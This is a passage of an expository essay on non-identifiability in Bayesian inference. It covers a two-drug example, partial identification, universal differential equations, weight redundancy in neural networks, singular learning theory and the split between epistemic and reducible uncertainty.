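p(φ_N | φ_I, data) = p(φ_N | φ_I)

The data never change what the observer believes about the remaining part given the identifiable part. In the drug study, φ_I is a + b and φ_N can be a. The prior implies that if a + b equals s, then a has mean s/2 and variance 1/2. Unlimited data reveal s but don't change this conditional distribution.

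The variance of *a* still halves. Gustafson calls this *indirect learning*, because the data provide information about *a* + *b*, and the prior links *a* + *b* to *a*. Comparing a parameter's prior with its posterior is therefore not a good test of identifiability. A blog post, *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), notes that the posterior of an unidentifiable parameter can differ from its prior. It adds that the posterior of an identifiable parameter can stay close to its prior if the data confirm what the observer already believed.

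Because the conditional belief never changes, the prior has a permanent influence. Suppose a second observer is almost sure that the second drug does nothing, and gives b a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1. Both observers see unlimited data and learn that a + b is 2. The first concludes that a is about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The second concludes that a is about 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a is really 1, the second observer is wrong by almost ten standard deviations, and more data from patients on both drugs will not reveal the mistake. The observers make identical predictions for patients on both drugs. For patients on the first drug alone, the difference in priors makes the second observer's predictive variability about a fiftieth of the first's.

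Gustafson (2020) studies priors that give some weight to an assumption that would make the model identifiable. Such priors do not avoid the problem. In the drug study, the observer could give probability 0.5 to b = 0 and 0.5 to the original prior for b. If a + b turns out to be 2, the probability that b = 0 falls to about 0.34 and stays there no matter how many more patients join the study.

Sometimes the data limit an unidentifiable parameter to a range. If both drugs are known to have effects between 0 and 1, and a + b is 0.1, then a must lie between 0 and 0.1. Statisticians call this range the *identified set* and say that a is *partially identified*. The range is narrow here, but if a + b were 1, a could be anything from 0 to 1. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the data provide no information about where in the set the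 parameter lies, so only the prior can make some values in the set more probable than others.

One response is to report only the identified set. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a prior on the identifiable quantity and converts its posterior into a posterior for the identified set. For the drugs, this means estimating a + b and reporting the range of values for a compatible with it. If the model is correct, the posterior concentrates on the true set. If a + b turned out to be 2.3, no pair of effects between 0 and 1 would fit, so the set would be empty, which would show that an assumption was wrong. Reporting only the set prevents the prior from affecting how values within it are weighted, but someone deciding whether to stop the second drug gets a range instead of probabilities.

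### Is it a difficulty?

Statisticians have disagreed for decades about how much non-identifiability matters. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) quotes Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". It also quotes Eberly and Carlin, who wrote in 2000 that it is in some sense a "non-issue", because a proper prior (one whose total probability is 1) always leads to a proper posterior. By contrast, Joseph Kadane held in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood and therefore the same for Bayesians as for everyone else.

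Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that a proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". The data provide no information about some quantities, so their posteriors are identical to their priors. In the drug study, a − b is such a quantity. San Martín and González likewise conclude that all learning takes place through the identifiable part of the model.

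These positions are largely compatible. Lindley was right that the calculation can be done, and Poirier was right that it cannot supply information missing from the data. They differ over whether a posterior that partly repeats the prior is useful. It can be if the prior is based on real knowledge, such as earlier trials of the second drug. If someone chose the prior for convenience, the remaining variance is as arbitrary as the prior.

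A prior alone could in principle make a parameter identifiable. Florens and Simoni show that this can happen naturally in some models with infinitely many parameters. In ordinary parametric models, they find that it requires a prior that completely fixes the unidentifiable parameter, and they call the result "completely artificial". An observer who is certain that b = 0 will learn a exactly, but only because they have assumed the value of b.

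Gustafson's simulations show that prior knowledge can reduce error more than identifiability does. He compared the one-population model, which is unidentifiable, with the two-population model on 200 simulated data sets of 2,000 people each. The populations' rates differed by 7 percentage points. The unidentifiable model, with a rough prior that the tests are good but imperfect, had a typical error of 0.019 in the overall rate, compared with 0.064 for the identifiable model with a flat prior. In comments on the paper, Johnson and Hanson, and separately Jaeyong Lee, argued that a fair comparison should give both models the same prior information. In the simulation that did so, the identifiable model's error fell to 0.021, so most of the unidentifiable model's advantage had come from its prior.

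In another simulated setting, one test had a specificity of only 0.65, which was unlikely under the same prior. The true rate was 15%, but the unidentifiable model overestimated it by 7 percentage points on average, and its 80% intervals contained the truth in only 4% of the data sets. With that prior, the identifiable model's intervals did little better, at 6%, but enough data would correct only the identifiable model.

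Lawrence Joseph, another commentator, questioned how rough the prior was, since it put 95% of its weight on accuracies between 0.66 and 0.96. He recommended showing results for a range of reasonable priors. This would help in the drug study, where the two observers' answers about a differ greatly but their answers about a + b do not. However, results that agree across priors can still be wrong, because all the priors tried may be wrong in the same way.

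### A case from differential equations

The same problem arises in models that combine known mechanisms with neural networks. A *universal differential equation* describes how a system changes over time and uses a neural network for a term whose form is unknown. Loman and Baker simulated chemical and biological systems, added noise to the measurements, and checked whether networks with at most 12 hidden units could recover the missing terms.

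Their simplest system is a substance that promotes its own production. If X is its concentration, A(X) its production rate and d its decay rate, then

dX/dt = A(X) − dX

Adding 0.5X to the production rate A(X) and 0.5 to the decay rate d leaves the right-hand side, A(X) − dX, unchanged. Only this difference is identifiable, however precise the measurements, just as only a + b is identifiable in the drug study. The fitted networks therefore learned a wide range of production curves that all matched the data.

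All solutions with the same right-hand side predict the same future for X if nobody interferes with the system. Their predictions differ if a treatment halves the decay rate, because the outcome then depends on d separately. Extra knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if production is known to level off at high concentrations, adding a multiple of X to it would break that constraint, so both A and d become identifiable.

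Loman and Baker then added a second substance, Y. X promotes the production of Y, and Y promotes the production of X at an unknown rate A(Y). This system is structurally identifiable. They fitted three versions of it: one with A fully known, one with only the general form of A's curve known, and one with a neural network in place of A. To see how much the data constrained the network, they fitted it repeatedly from different random starts, typically keeping 100 to 200 successful fits.

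All three versions reproduced the measurements. But with measurements of X alone, the two versions with an unknown A predicted Y wrongly, and their predicted trajectories for Y varied substantially between fits. A wide range of decay rates also fitted the data. When the researchers measured Y as well, the fits recovered both trajectories and learned production curves close to the true one, even with noisier measurements. Measuring X alone was also sufficient if the measurements were much more frequent and precise, so the original failure was practical rather than structural. In the one-substance system, by contrast, better measurements of X could not have separated production from decay.

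Predictions cannot always be judged by how precisely the data determine the parameters. In the two-substance system, better data improved the predictions and the parameter estimates together. Loman and Baker fitted a model of an insect population to counts of larvae and adults, with the larval death rate unknown, and used it to predict the number of eggs. When a network represented the death rate, better data improved the predictions and the death-rate estimate faster than the estimate of the egg-laying rate. Using a network instead of the known death-rate formula also made the predictions and both estimates much worse, though a similar replacement had done little harm in the two-substance system.

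Assumptions can partly substitute for data. The researchers measured only the last of four substances in a chain where each suppresses production of the next. An unconstrained network made large errors in estimating the other three. A network that could only produce a falling curve between the true upper and lower limits estimated all three accurately, although such exact limits are rarely available in practice.

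All these results come from simulated data. Loman and Baker mostly kept only fits that explained the data at least as well as the true parameters did, which requires knowing the true parameters. *Enhancing Dynamical System Modeling through Interpretable Machine Learning Augmentations* (Jacobsen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports unidentifiable parameters with laboratory measurements. It models how a protective coating forms on metal when a current passes through a bath. In the initial model, the coating starts to form only after both the current and the accumulated charge pass unknown thresholds. If the charge always reaches its threshold last, for example, many values of the current threshold fit equally well.

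Even with about 243,000 data points from six experimental set-ups, the team could not estimate the model's parameters accurately because of identifiability problems. They changed the model to make its parameters identifiable, and it generalized better across experimental conditions. It still missed important behaviour in the measurements, so they had to add neural-network terms to capture it.

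## Parameter uncertainty that remains when a neural network's function is known

In the drug study, uncertainty about the parameters mattered because a doctor might prescribe one drug without the other. A neural network's weights, however, can be unidentifiable without affecting any prediction, because different weights can give the same output for every input. In a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Rügamer calculates how much uncertainty about the weights remains in a simple class of networks once data have determined the function. Rügamer treats this remaining uncertainty as epistemic uncertainty that no amount of data removes.

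### Two weights and one slope

The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b:

y = abx + noise

Suppose the true slope, β, is 1. Unlimited data reveal that ab = 1, but a and b could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0.5, or −4 and −0.25. All these pairs give the same prediction at every x.

Give each weight a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the posterior for a after unlimited data, keep only the pairs whose product is within a tiny distance of 1. The prior density at the pair (a, 1/a) is proportional to exp(−(a² + 1/a²)/2), and the range of b that keeps the product close enough to 1 has a width proportional to 1/|a|. Multiplying the two gives the limiting density:

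p(a) ∝ exp(−(a² + 1/a²)/2) / |a|

Positive and negative values of a are equally likely, so its mean is 0 and its variance is the average of a². This average is K₁(1)/K₀(1), or about 1.43, where K₀ and K₁ are modified Bessel functions, which are defined by integrals of this form. The weight b has the same variance. But with n inputs whose average square is 1 and noise of variance σ², predictive variability at input x is about σ²x²/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

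The limiting variance of 1.43 is higher than the prior variance of 1. Learning the slope rules out pairs in which both weights are close to zero, and those are the pairs with the highest prior density.

For linear networks of this kind, with d weights and a prior variance of τ² for each, Rügamer gives the total remaining variance as dτ². That would be 2 here, but the two weights actually have a total variance of 2.86. The formula is correct only as an average over the slopes that the prior allows. At a particular slope β, each weight has a limiting variance of |β|K₁(|β|)/K₀(|β|):

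| True slope | Variance of each weight | Total for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 4.91 |
| Average over the prior | 1 | 2 |

The average has to equal the prior variance, because each weight has a mean of zero whatever the slope turns out to be.

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) study a wider linear network, whose slope is the sum of M products like ab. They find that the variance of each weight approaches its prior variance as M grows. At a slope of 1, this variance is 1.43 for one hidden unit, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred, so dτ² is a good approximation for wide networks.

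### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Rügamer's main results concern networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* neurons. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the p inputs, applies relu, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network adds up the results from its M neurons:

f(x) = Σ v_m relu(u_m · x)

Here u_m is the list of neuron m's incoming weights and v_m is its outgoing weight, so each neuron has p + 1 weights.

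Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A network with five distinct neurons therefore has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 equivalent orderings. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged. However, training usually includes a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. Among a neuron's rescaled versions, the penalty is smallest when the absolute value of the outgoing weight equals the Euclidean length of the vector of incoming weights.

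Rügamer concludes that if the network has exactly as many neurons as the function needs, unlimited data narrow the posterior to the orderings of a single best setting. Take the function

f(x) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂)

One neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Listed neuron by neuron, the six weights are (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1) in one ordering and (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1) in the other. Four weights differ between the orderings, so if both orderings are equally probable, each of these four has a variance of 1/4. The *trace* of the weight covariance, which is the sum of the weights' variances, is therefore 1, although predictive variability is zero at every input.

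In general, the trace is the sum of the squared distances between each neuron's weights and the average neuron's weights. It measures how much the neurons differ from one another, and more data will not reduce it.

The penalty fixes the scale of the best setting, but a posterior with a fixed prior also includes other settings, which this calculation leaves out. In the two-weight model, the penalty is smallest when a and b are both 1 or both −1, but even among positive values a has a variance of 0.23. If the six weights above have standard normal priors, including the rescaled versions raises the trace from 1 to about 2.6. A narrower prior would bring the trace closer to 1.

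### Splitting one neuron among several

An overparametrized network has more neurons than are necessary to represent the function, and several of them can together compute what one neuron could. Suppose a neuron has input weights (1, 0) and output weight 1. Two neurons can replace it, one with input weights (0.6, 0) and output weight 0.6, and the other with input weights (0.8, 0) and output weight 0.8. They contribute 0.36 relu(x₁) and 0.64 relu(x₁), which add up to the original neuron's relu(x₁). The squared weights still add up to 2, so the penalty is also unchanged.

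More generally, if the copies' weights are the original weights multiplied by r₁, r₂ and so on, the function and the penalty stay the same whenever r₁² + r₂² + … = 1. The share of copy m is c_m = r_m². A share can take any value between 0 and 1, so the equivalent settings form continuous curves and surfaces, whereas reordering alone gives only separate points. With one surplus neuron, a function that needs two neurons has six such curves, one for each way of assigning three neurons to two roles. The curves meet only where a neuron's share is zero.

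Neither the data nor the penalty favours one split over another, so the distribution of shares depends on how much of the weight space lies near each split. Each neuron has p + 1 weights, and in a space with p + 1 dimensions, a thin shell of radius r has a volume proportional to rᵖ. The density of the multipliers is therefore proportional to r₁ᵖ × r₂ᵖ × …, restricted to values whose squares add up to 1. Changing variables from r to c = r² contributes a factor of c^(−1/2) for each copy, so the density of the shares is proportional to

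c₁^((p+1)/2 − 1) × c₂^((p+1)/2 − 1) × …

This is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution for shares that add up to 1, with all its parameters equal to α = (p + 1)/2. Rügamer takes this result from Kobialka and colleagues. With k copies, each share has a mean of 1/k and a variance of

(k − 1) / (k²(kα + 1))

With five inputs, α is 3. If there are two copies, each share has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/28 (standard deviation 0.19). With 100 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, so the two shares are almost equal.

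In a very wide network, each copy is small and the variance of its weights shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but the variance summed over all copies does not shrink, because there are more of them. With five inputs, this total is about 4% of the original neuron's squared length for two copies and approaches 8% as the number of copies grows.

The derivation depends on what counts as near a split. The factor rᵖ is appropriate if each neuron's direction can vary by the same angle whatever its size, so that larger neurons have more room to move. Rügamer instead defines nearness by a region of constant width around the equivalent settings. Taken literally, that definition gives α = 1/2 and a variance of 1/8 for two copies, and makes very unequal splits the most likely. Kobialka and colleagues explicitly assume the missing step, that the volume of the surrounding region factorizes in a particular way.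 They also hold the assignment of neurons to roles fixed.

The network also computes the same function if a surplus neuron has an outgoing weight of zero and any incoming weights, or if two surplus neurons cancel each other out. These settings incur a larger penalty than the best splits, so the Dirichlet law excludes them, but the full posterior does not. Kobialka and colleagues therefore warn that their analysis is local and does not determine the full distribution of a weight.

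### Experiments with a known function

Rügamer tested the theory on data from a simulated network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. He fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons to data sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. In each run, he began with ordinary training from a random start, then sampled 1,000 parameter settings from the posterior. Because the true network was known, he could match each fitted neuron to the true neuron it most resembled.

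In the five-neuron networks, predictive variability fell toward zero as the data grew, while the trace of the weight covariance stayed constant. Within a single ordering of the neurons, the weight variance also vanished, so Rügamer attributes the remaining variance entirely to reordering. Rescaling should leave some variance even within one ordering, but its contribution was presumably small under his prior.

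The predictions converged despite the surplus neurons. With 64 examples, the typical prediction error was 0.220 for the five-neuron network and 0.299 for the forty-neuron network. With 2,048 examples, the errors fell to 0.203 and 0.204.

The shares in the wider networks closely followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 copies. This supports α = 3 over the 1/2 that the uniform-width definition implies. The copies' average size and average squared size also matched the theory. The samplers moved freely among splits but rarely changed the order of the neurons, with fewer than one expected switch per run. Sampling from a single starting point will therefore miss most of the variance due to reordering, but using several random starts will reveal it.

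Two further experiments examined procedures that use weights directly. One concerned *continual learning*, in which a network learns a new task without forgetting an old one. Elastic weight consolidation estimates each weight's importance to the old task and penalizes changes to important weights. It treats each weight separately, so it discourages shifting contributions from one copy of a neuron to another even when the function stays the same.

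Rügamer trained a twenty-neuron network on two tasks that needed the same five hidden features but combined them differently. Redundancy inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold. Correcting for it lowered the error on the new task by about 0.125 and gave better results at all five penalty strengths, from 1 to 100. But the correction used knowledge of which neurons were equivalent, and the reported comparison covers only the new task. A weaker penalty also makes a new task easier to learn, so we would need errors on the old task to tell whether the correction preserves earlier learning better than lowering the penalty does.

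The other experiment concerned convergence diagnostics, which compare sampling runs from different starting points. Runs can settle on different weights for the same function and make identical predictions, so disagreement between their weights does not necessarily mean that they have explored the posterior inadequately, although that is the usual conclusion. In a forty-neuron network, uncertainty about the weights stayed almost constant as the labelled data grew from 64 to 16,384 examples. A measure based on the function passed its preset threshold in the fifth round of data collection. If data collection had continued until the weights were certain, it would have gone on indefinitely. Rügamer reports that subtracting the variance due to splitting also makes the weight-based diagnostic more accurate.

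### Deeper networks and other priors

The exact formulas apply to networks with one hidden layer and normal priors, and they assume that the network can represent the true function. Rügamer notes that the argument extends to hidden neurons with a *bias*, a constant added before relu, by treating the constant as another input. A different prior could change the distribution of shares. Deeper networks have the same ways of reordering and splitting neurons, but combining layers creates others that the theory does not describe.

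Kobialka and colleagues sampled deeper networks, with four hidden layers, in one case drawing 10 million weight settings from 10,000 separate runs. Weights in the middle layers had posterior distributions close to their priors, while many in the first and last layers did not. A local calculation explains why weights can stay close to their priors. If changing the weights in some direction does not affect the outputs on the training data, the posterior variance in that direction equals the prior variance.

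Training on the data had still produced complicated correlations among the weights, although many of them individually looked much as they had before training. The quality of the combined predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 runs, so good predictions did not require visiting every equivalent setting of the weights.

### Why predictions still converge

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not cover these models, because it requires positive Fisher information in every direction. In the two-weight model, the Fisher information from one observation is the matrix

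| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

multiplied by the average of x² and divided by the noise variance. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so there is always a direction with no information. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls a model *regular* if it is identifiable and its Fisher information is positive in every direction, and *singular* otherwise. According to *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), almost all learning machines are singular.

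Predictions can converge even if the parameters remain uncertain, because the posterior only has to concentrate on the set of parameter settings that predict well. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* measures the size of this set using V(ε), the prior probability of settings whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is less than ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is called the *real log canonical threshold*.

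In a regular model with two parameters, the good settings form a small disc around the true values. The disc's radius is proportional to √ε and its area to ε, so λ = 1. In the two-weight model, the good settings form a strip along the curve ab = 1. As ε falls, the strip narrows but keeps its length, so its area is proportional to √ε and λ = 1/2, the same as for a model whose only parameter is the slope.

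The value of λ determines how fast predictions improve. After n observations, the data have largely ruled out settings whose divergence from the truth is much more than 1/n. The surviving settings had a prior probability of about n^(−λ), so the model's average probability for the whole data set is lower than the true process's by about that factor. On a logarithmic scale the gap is λ log n. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives Watanabe's fuller result:

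−log Z(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

Here Z(n) is the model's average probability for the data relative to the best setting, and m is a whole number that depends on the shape of the set of good settings.

The gap is also the total extra loss from predicting each observation from those before it. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n with each new observation, the expected extra loss on the next prediction is about λ/n. In the two-weight model this is 1/(2n), or 0.0005 after a thousand observations. Treating both weights as identifiable would double this figure.

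A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. In singular models λ is generally smaller, and *Learning Capacity* (2023) notes that a smaller λ means a lower average loss on new data. Rügamer's five-neuron network has 30 weights, but rescaling makes one direction redundant for each neuron, so λ is 12.5 instead of 15. Each surplus neuron adds at most 1/2 to λ, because a near-zero outgoing weight makes its effect negligible, whatever its incoming weights are. The forty-neuron network has 240 weights, but its λ is at most 30, a quarter of the 120 for a regular model with as many parameters.

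Predictive variability falls at the same rate. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* distinguishes the error of the prediction averaged over the posterior from the average error of predictions that each use one parameter setting drawn from the posterior. With normal noise of variance σ², the gap between them is approximately the average predictive variability divided by 2σ². In Watanabe's theory, both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n when the model can represent the truth, so predictive variability must shrink at least that fast.

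These rates hold for large samples and an exact posterior, when new inputs come from the same source as the training data. They also assume the model is correct, in which case *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) calls the true process *realizable*. Under those conditions, redundant weights do not stop predictions from converging.

### Does not knowing the weights count as ignorance?

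Rügamer's calculations show that uncertainty about weights can persist after the function is known. Whether to call that uncertainty epistemic is a separate question.

Suppose someone knows that a process follows relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) but does not know which neuron comes first in a network that represents it. The two orderings are equally probable, so the posterior over them has an entropy of 1 bit. Both orderings give the same output at every input, so this bit reflects no uncertainty about the process, and the mutual-information term for any prediction is zero. If the network is already in use, its engineers can read its weights from a file, so the ordering is not unknown either. They can still be uncertain about another training run, because they do not know which weights it would produce.

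*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, published a month after Rügamer's paper, makes a similar argument in response to it. It does not dispute the mathematics, but describes Rügamer's case as a "dual" of its own. Rügamer's irreducible uncertainty is about the weights and does not affect predictions, whereas the response studies uncertainty in the predictions that people act on.

The proposed measure also depends on the model's parameterization. Numbering the neurons by the size of their first incoming weight would leave the two-neuron example with only one ordering and reduce its trace from 1 to 0, without adding any information about the process. Recording every weight in units a tenth as large would instead raise the trace to 100. In his experiments, Rügamer adds the trace to predictive variability to obtain an extended measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a model of blood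 pressure, this means adding squared units of pressure to squared units of the network's weights, so the choice of units determines which term dominates.

Detecting this uncertainty depends on whether one measures uncertainty about the weights or about the prediction, not on whether one uses variance or entropy. Both measures give zero for predictions after unlimited data, and both give a positive value for the two orderings. Rügamer nevertheless presents the ability to detect this uncertainty as an advantage of variance over information-theoretic measures.

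The best argument for Rügamer's position is that some procedures use weights. His continual-learning experiment shows that redundancy can distort estimates of importance, and he expects similar problems in compressing networks and interpreting their internal workings. Removing the first neuron in the example leaves relu(x₂) in one ordering and relu(x₁) in the other, so someone who plans to remove "neuron 1" before seeing the trained network is uncertain which function will remain. But the remedy is to match equivalent neurons or compare functions, and more training data will not help. Rügamer agrees that working with functions largely avoids the problem.

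The argument is much stronger when parameters have a physical meaning. Suppose a in the two-weight model is the fraction of a drug that the body absorbs from a pill, and b is the effect of each absorbed unit. Data from patients who take the pill determine only the product ab. An injection would bypass absorption, so its effect would depend on b alone. The pairs (0.5, 2) and (0.25, 4) predict the same response to a pill, but the second predicts twice the response to an injection. The decay rate in Loman and Baker's one-substance system was uncertain in the same way.

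So the same equation can describe ignorance in one application and redundancy in another. If two parameter settings would give different results under some measurement or intervention on the process, not knowing which is correct is epistemic uncertainty, even if more data from the current source could never resolve it. If they differ only in how the neurons are numbered or how the computation is divided among them, there is nothing more to learn about the process. Most of the variance that Rügamer calculates comes from differences of this second kind, so it does not contradict the claim that a network's epistemic uncertainty about its predictions can vanish with more data.

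## Predictions that more data from the same source cannot settle

The convergence results for overparametrized networks assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. If they come from elsewhere, a prediction can stay uncertain however much training data is added, even with a correct model and exact updating. In the June 2026 preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Robin Young of the University of Cambridge uses a very small example of this to argue that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual definition.

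### A hidden bit

In the example, the input X is either 0 or 1. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit J at the start, and J never changes. At X = 0, every label is a new fair coin flip, independent of J. At X = 1, every label equals J. All the training examples come from X = 0, but the query is at X = 1. The observer knows all of this except the value of J.

Each training label has probability 1/2 whether J is 0 or 1, so any data set of n labels has likelihood (1/2)ⁿ either way. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the two values of J stay at 1 to 1, and the predicted probability of a 1 at the query stays at 1/2, however large n is.

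The entropy of the prediction is therefore always 1 bit. Young uses natural logarithms, so the same entropy is log 2, or about 0.693 *nats*. Someone who knew J could predict the label at X = 1 with certainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual-information term is log 2 for every n. Variance splits the same way, with an aleatoric part of 0 and a predictive variability of 0.25. Yet a single label collected at X = 1 would reveal J and remove all the uncertainty.

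J is unidentifiable from data at X = 0, just as the difference between the two drugs' effects was unidentifiable from patients who took equal doses of both. But the data from those patients still halved the variance of the first drug's effect, while the training data here don't help answer the query at all.

### Which data would help

To describe such cases, Young defines an *acquisition plan* as a policy for collecting further observations, which may depend on the results so far. An *acquisition class* is a set of plans that always includes the plan of collecting nothing. The epistemic uncertainty that a class A cannot remove is

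EU∞(A) = inf E[I(J; Y* | D, Z₁, …, Z_k)]

where D is the existing data, the Zs are the new observations and Y* is the outcome at the query. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that the plans in A can reach or approach with any budget k. For the class of further draws from X = 0, it is log 2. For any class that includes a single draw from X = 1, it is zero. Adding plans to a class can only lower the value or leave it unchanged.

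This leads to a division into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if J were known. *Sample-reducible* uncertainty is the epistemic part that unlimited data from the current source would remove. *Mechanism-reducible* uncertainty is the further part that data from a different source, or data collected in a different way, would remove. Young defines the parts with mutual information, but they can also be calculated with variance:

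| Prediction | Aleatoric | Sample-reducible | Mechanism-reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next flip of a coin with a uniform prior | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Effect of one unit of the first drug alone, before the study | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Label at X = 1 in the hidden-bit example | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the drug example, the current source is patients who take both drugs, and a few patients on the first drug alone would provide the missing information. The three parts add up to the total only if the wider class can remove all the epistemic uncertainty. If nobody can ever collect a label at X = 1, the 0.25 belongs to a fourth part, the epistemic uncertainty that no available data can remove.

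*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) already made a similar distinction for *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over functions. It defines the irreducible uncertainty at an input as the variance that would remain if the function were known throughout the region that can be sampled. It notes that this variance is typically positive outside that region.

For example, suppose the function has variance 1 at every input, and its values at two inputs a distance d apart have correlation e^(−d). Even for someone who knows the function perfectly up to the edge of the sampled region, its value at a distance d beyond the edge has variance 1 − e^(−2d). This is 0.18 at a distance of 0.1, 0.86 at 1, and almost 1 at 5. Many cases therefore lie between the coin, where all the epistemic uncertainty is sample-reducible, and the hidden bit, where none of it is.

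### Does the measure contradict the definition?

Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements in every problem:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

In the hidden-bit example, all the uncertainty at the query is epistemic under the first statement, but none of it is under the second, because training data never reduce it. If all uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric, the second statement implies that this uncertainty is aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero.

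The proof is correct, so one of the statements has to change. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026), a paper on emotion labelling, in effect keeps the second. It counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more annotators would remove it, and calls whatever remains under the same protocol aleatoric. In the hidden-bit example, this definition makes the uncertainty about J aleatoric, even though one label from X = 1 would remove it. An uncertainty could also change from aleatoric to epistemic because someone received permission to collect a new kind of data, even if neither the process nor anyone's knowledge of it had changed.

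Replacing mutual information with variance leads to the same contradiction, because predictive variability stays at 0.25. Wimmer and colleagues already consider mutual information a poor measure of ignorance, but any measure that fits the second statement could hardly be better, because it would have to assign zero epistemic uncertainty to an observer who knows nothing about J.

The most natural way to resolve the contradiction is the reply mentioned earlier, that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some kind of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman lend this some support, since they introduce the distinction in their survey by asking whether uncertainty can be reduced "through additional information", which would include a label from X = 1. On this reading, the hidden bit is epistemic and reducible.

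However, the reply depends on what "some data" means. If it includes any observation, even of J itself, then an uncertainty is reducible whenever learning J would remove it. The mutual-information term already measures this, so the second statement adds nothing to the first. If "some data" means only data that people could realistically collect, reducibility depends on the acquisition class, and a high epistemic term alone is no reason to collect more data from the same source.

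The theorem is a strong objection to the practices described earlier that rely on the narrow definition, which Young calls "rarely defended and routinely operationalized". It leaves open the claim that epistemic uncertainty vanishes if the data bear on the query, because the data in the hidden-bit example do not.

The decision-based definition in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* avoids the contradiction similarly, with a data-acquisition policy in the role of Young's acquisition class. The reducible uncertainty at the query is zero if the policy samples only X = 0, and log 2 if it also samples X = 1.

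### When informative examples are rare

Real data sources may seldom exclude a region completely. For example, a hospital for adults may treat an occasional child. Young concedes that the contradiction is exact only if the training data never include X = 1, but shows that rare examples may make little difference in practice.

The calculation uses a noisy version of the example, in which a label at X = 1 equals J only 90% of the time. Even if J were known, the label at the query would have an entropy of 0.325 nats, which is the aleatoric term. The mutual-information term is log 2 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, and no amount of training data from X = 0 alone changes it.

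Labels from X = 1 reduce epistemic uncertainty quickly. One label lowers the average to 0.146 nats, three lower it to 0.041, and ten lower it to 0.0008. Young proves that the average after k labels is at most 0.6ᵏ. The 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9), which measures how much the label distributions for J = 0 and J = 1 overlap.

Now suppose that a fraction η of the training examples come from X = 1. Young proves that at least a quarter of the original 0.368 nats remains, on average, as long as

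n × η × (1 − 2ε)² ≤ 1/2

where ε is the noise rate, here 0.1. If one example in 10,000 comes from X = 1, the condition holds for any n up to 7,812. After 7,800 examples, then, at least 0.092 nats remain.

This is only a lower bound, and the actual figure is much higher. With 7,800 examples there is a 46% chance that none of them came from X = 1, in which case the observer has learned nothing about J. Averaging over the possible numbers of informative examples gives:

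| Training examples | Average number from X = 1 | Epistemic uncertainty remaining (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.347 |
| 7,800 | 0.78 | 0.234 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 |

The uncertainty is sample-reducible in principle, since unlimited data would remove it. But with only 7,800 examples, most of it will probably remain. Ten labels collected deliberately at X = 1 would reduce the uncertainty more than 100,000 collected in the usual way.

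### How much an observation is worth

Young also derives a formula for how much any new observation Z reduces the epistemic term. It starts from the information that Z and the outcome Y* together provide about J. One can add up this information in either order:

I(J; Y*) + I(J; Z | Y*) = I(J; Z) + I(J; Y* | Z)

Everything here is also conditional on the existing data. Rearranging gives the value of the observation, which is the epistemic term before seeing Z minus its average afterwards:

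I(J; Y*) − I(J; Y* | Z) = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y*)

The first term on the right is the information that Z provides about J. The second, which Young calls redundancy, is the information that Z would still provide about J if the outcome at the query were already known. This information is irrelevant to the query, so the formula subtracts it.

Suppose that J consists of two independent fair bits and that the outcome at the query equals the first. One available measurement reports the first bit but is wrong 10% of the time, and another reports the second bit without error. The noisy measurement provides 0.53 bits of information about J. Knowing the outcome would make all of that information redundant, so the measurement's value is 0.53 bits. The error-free measurement provides 1 bit of information about J, but its value is zero because all of that information would still be new after the outcome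 was known.

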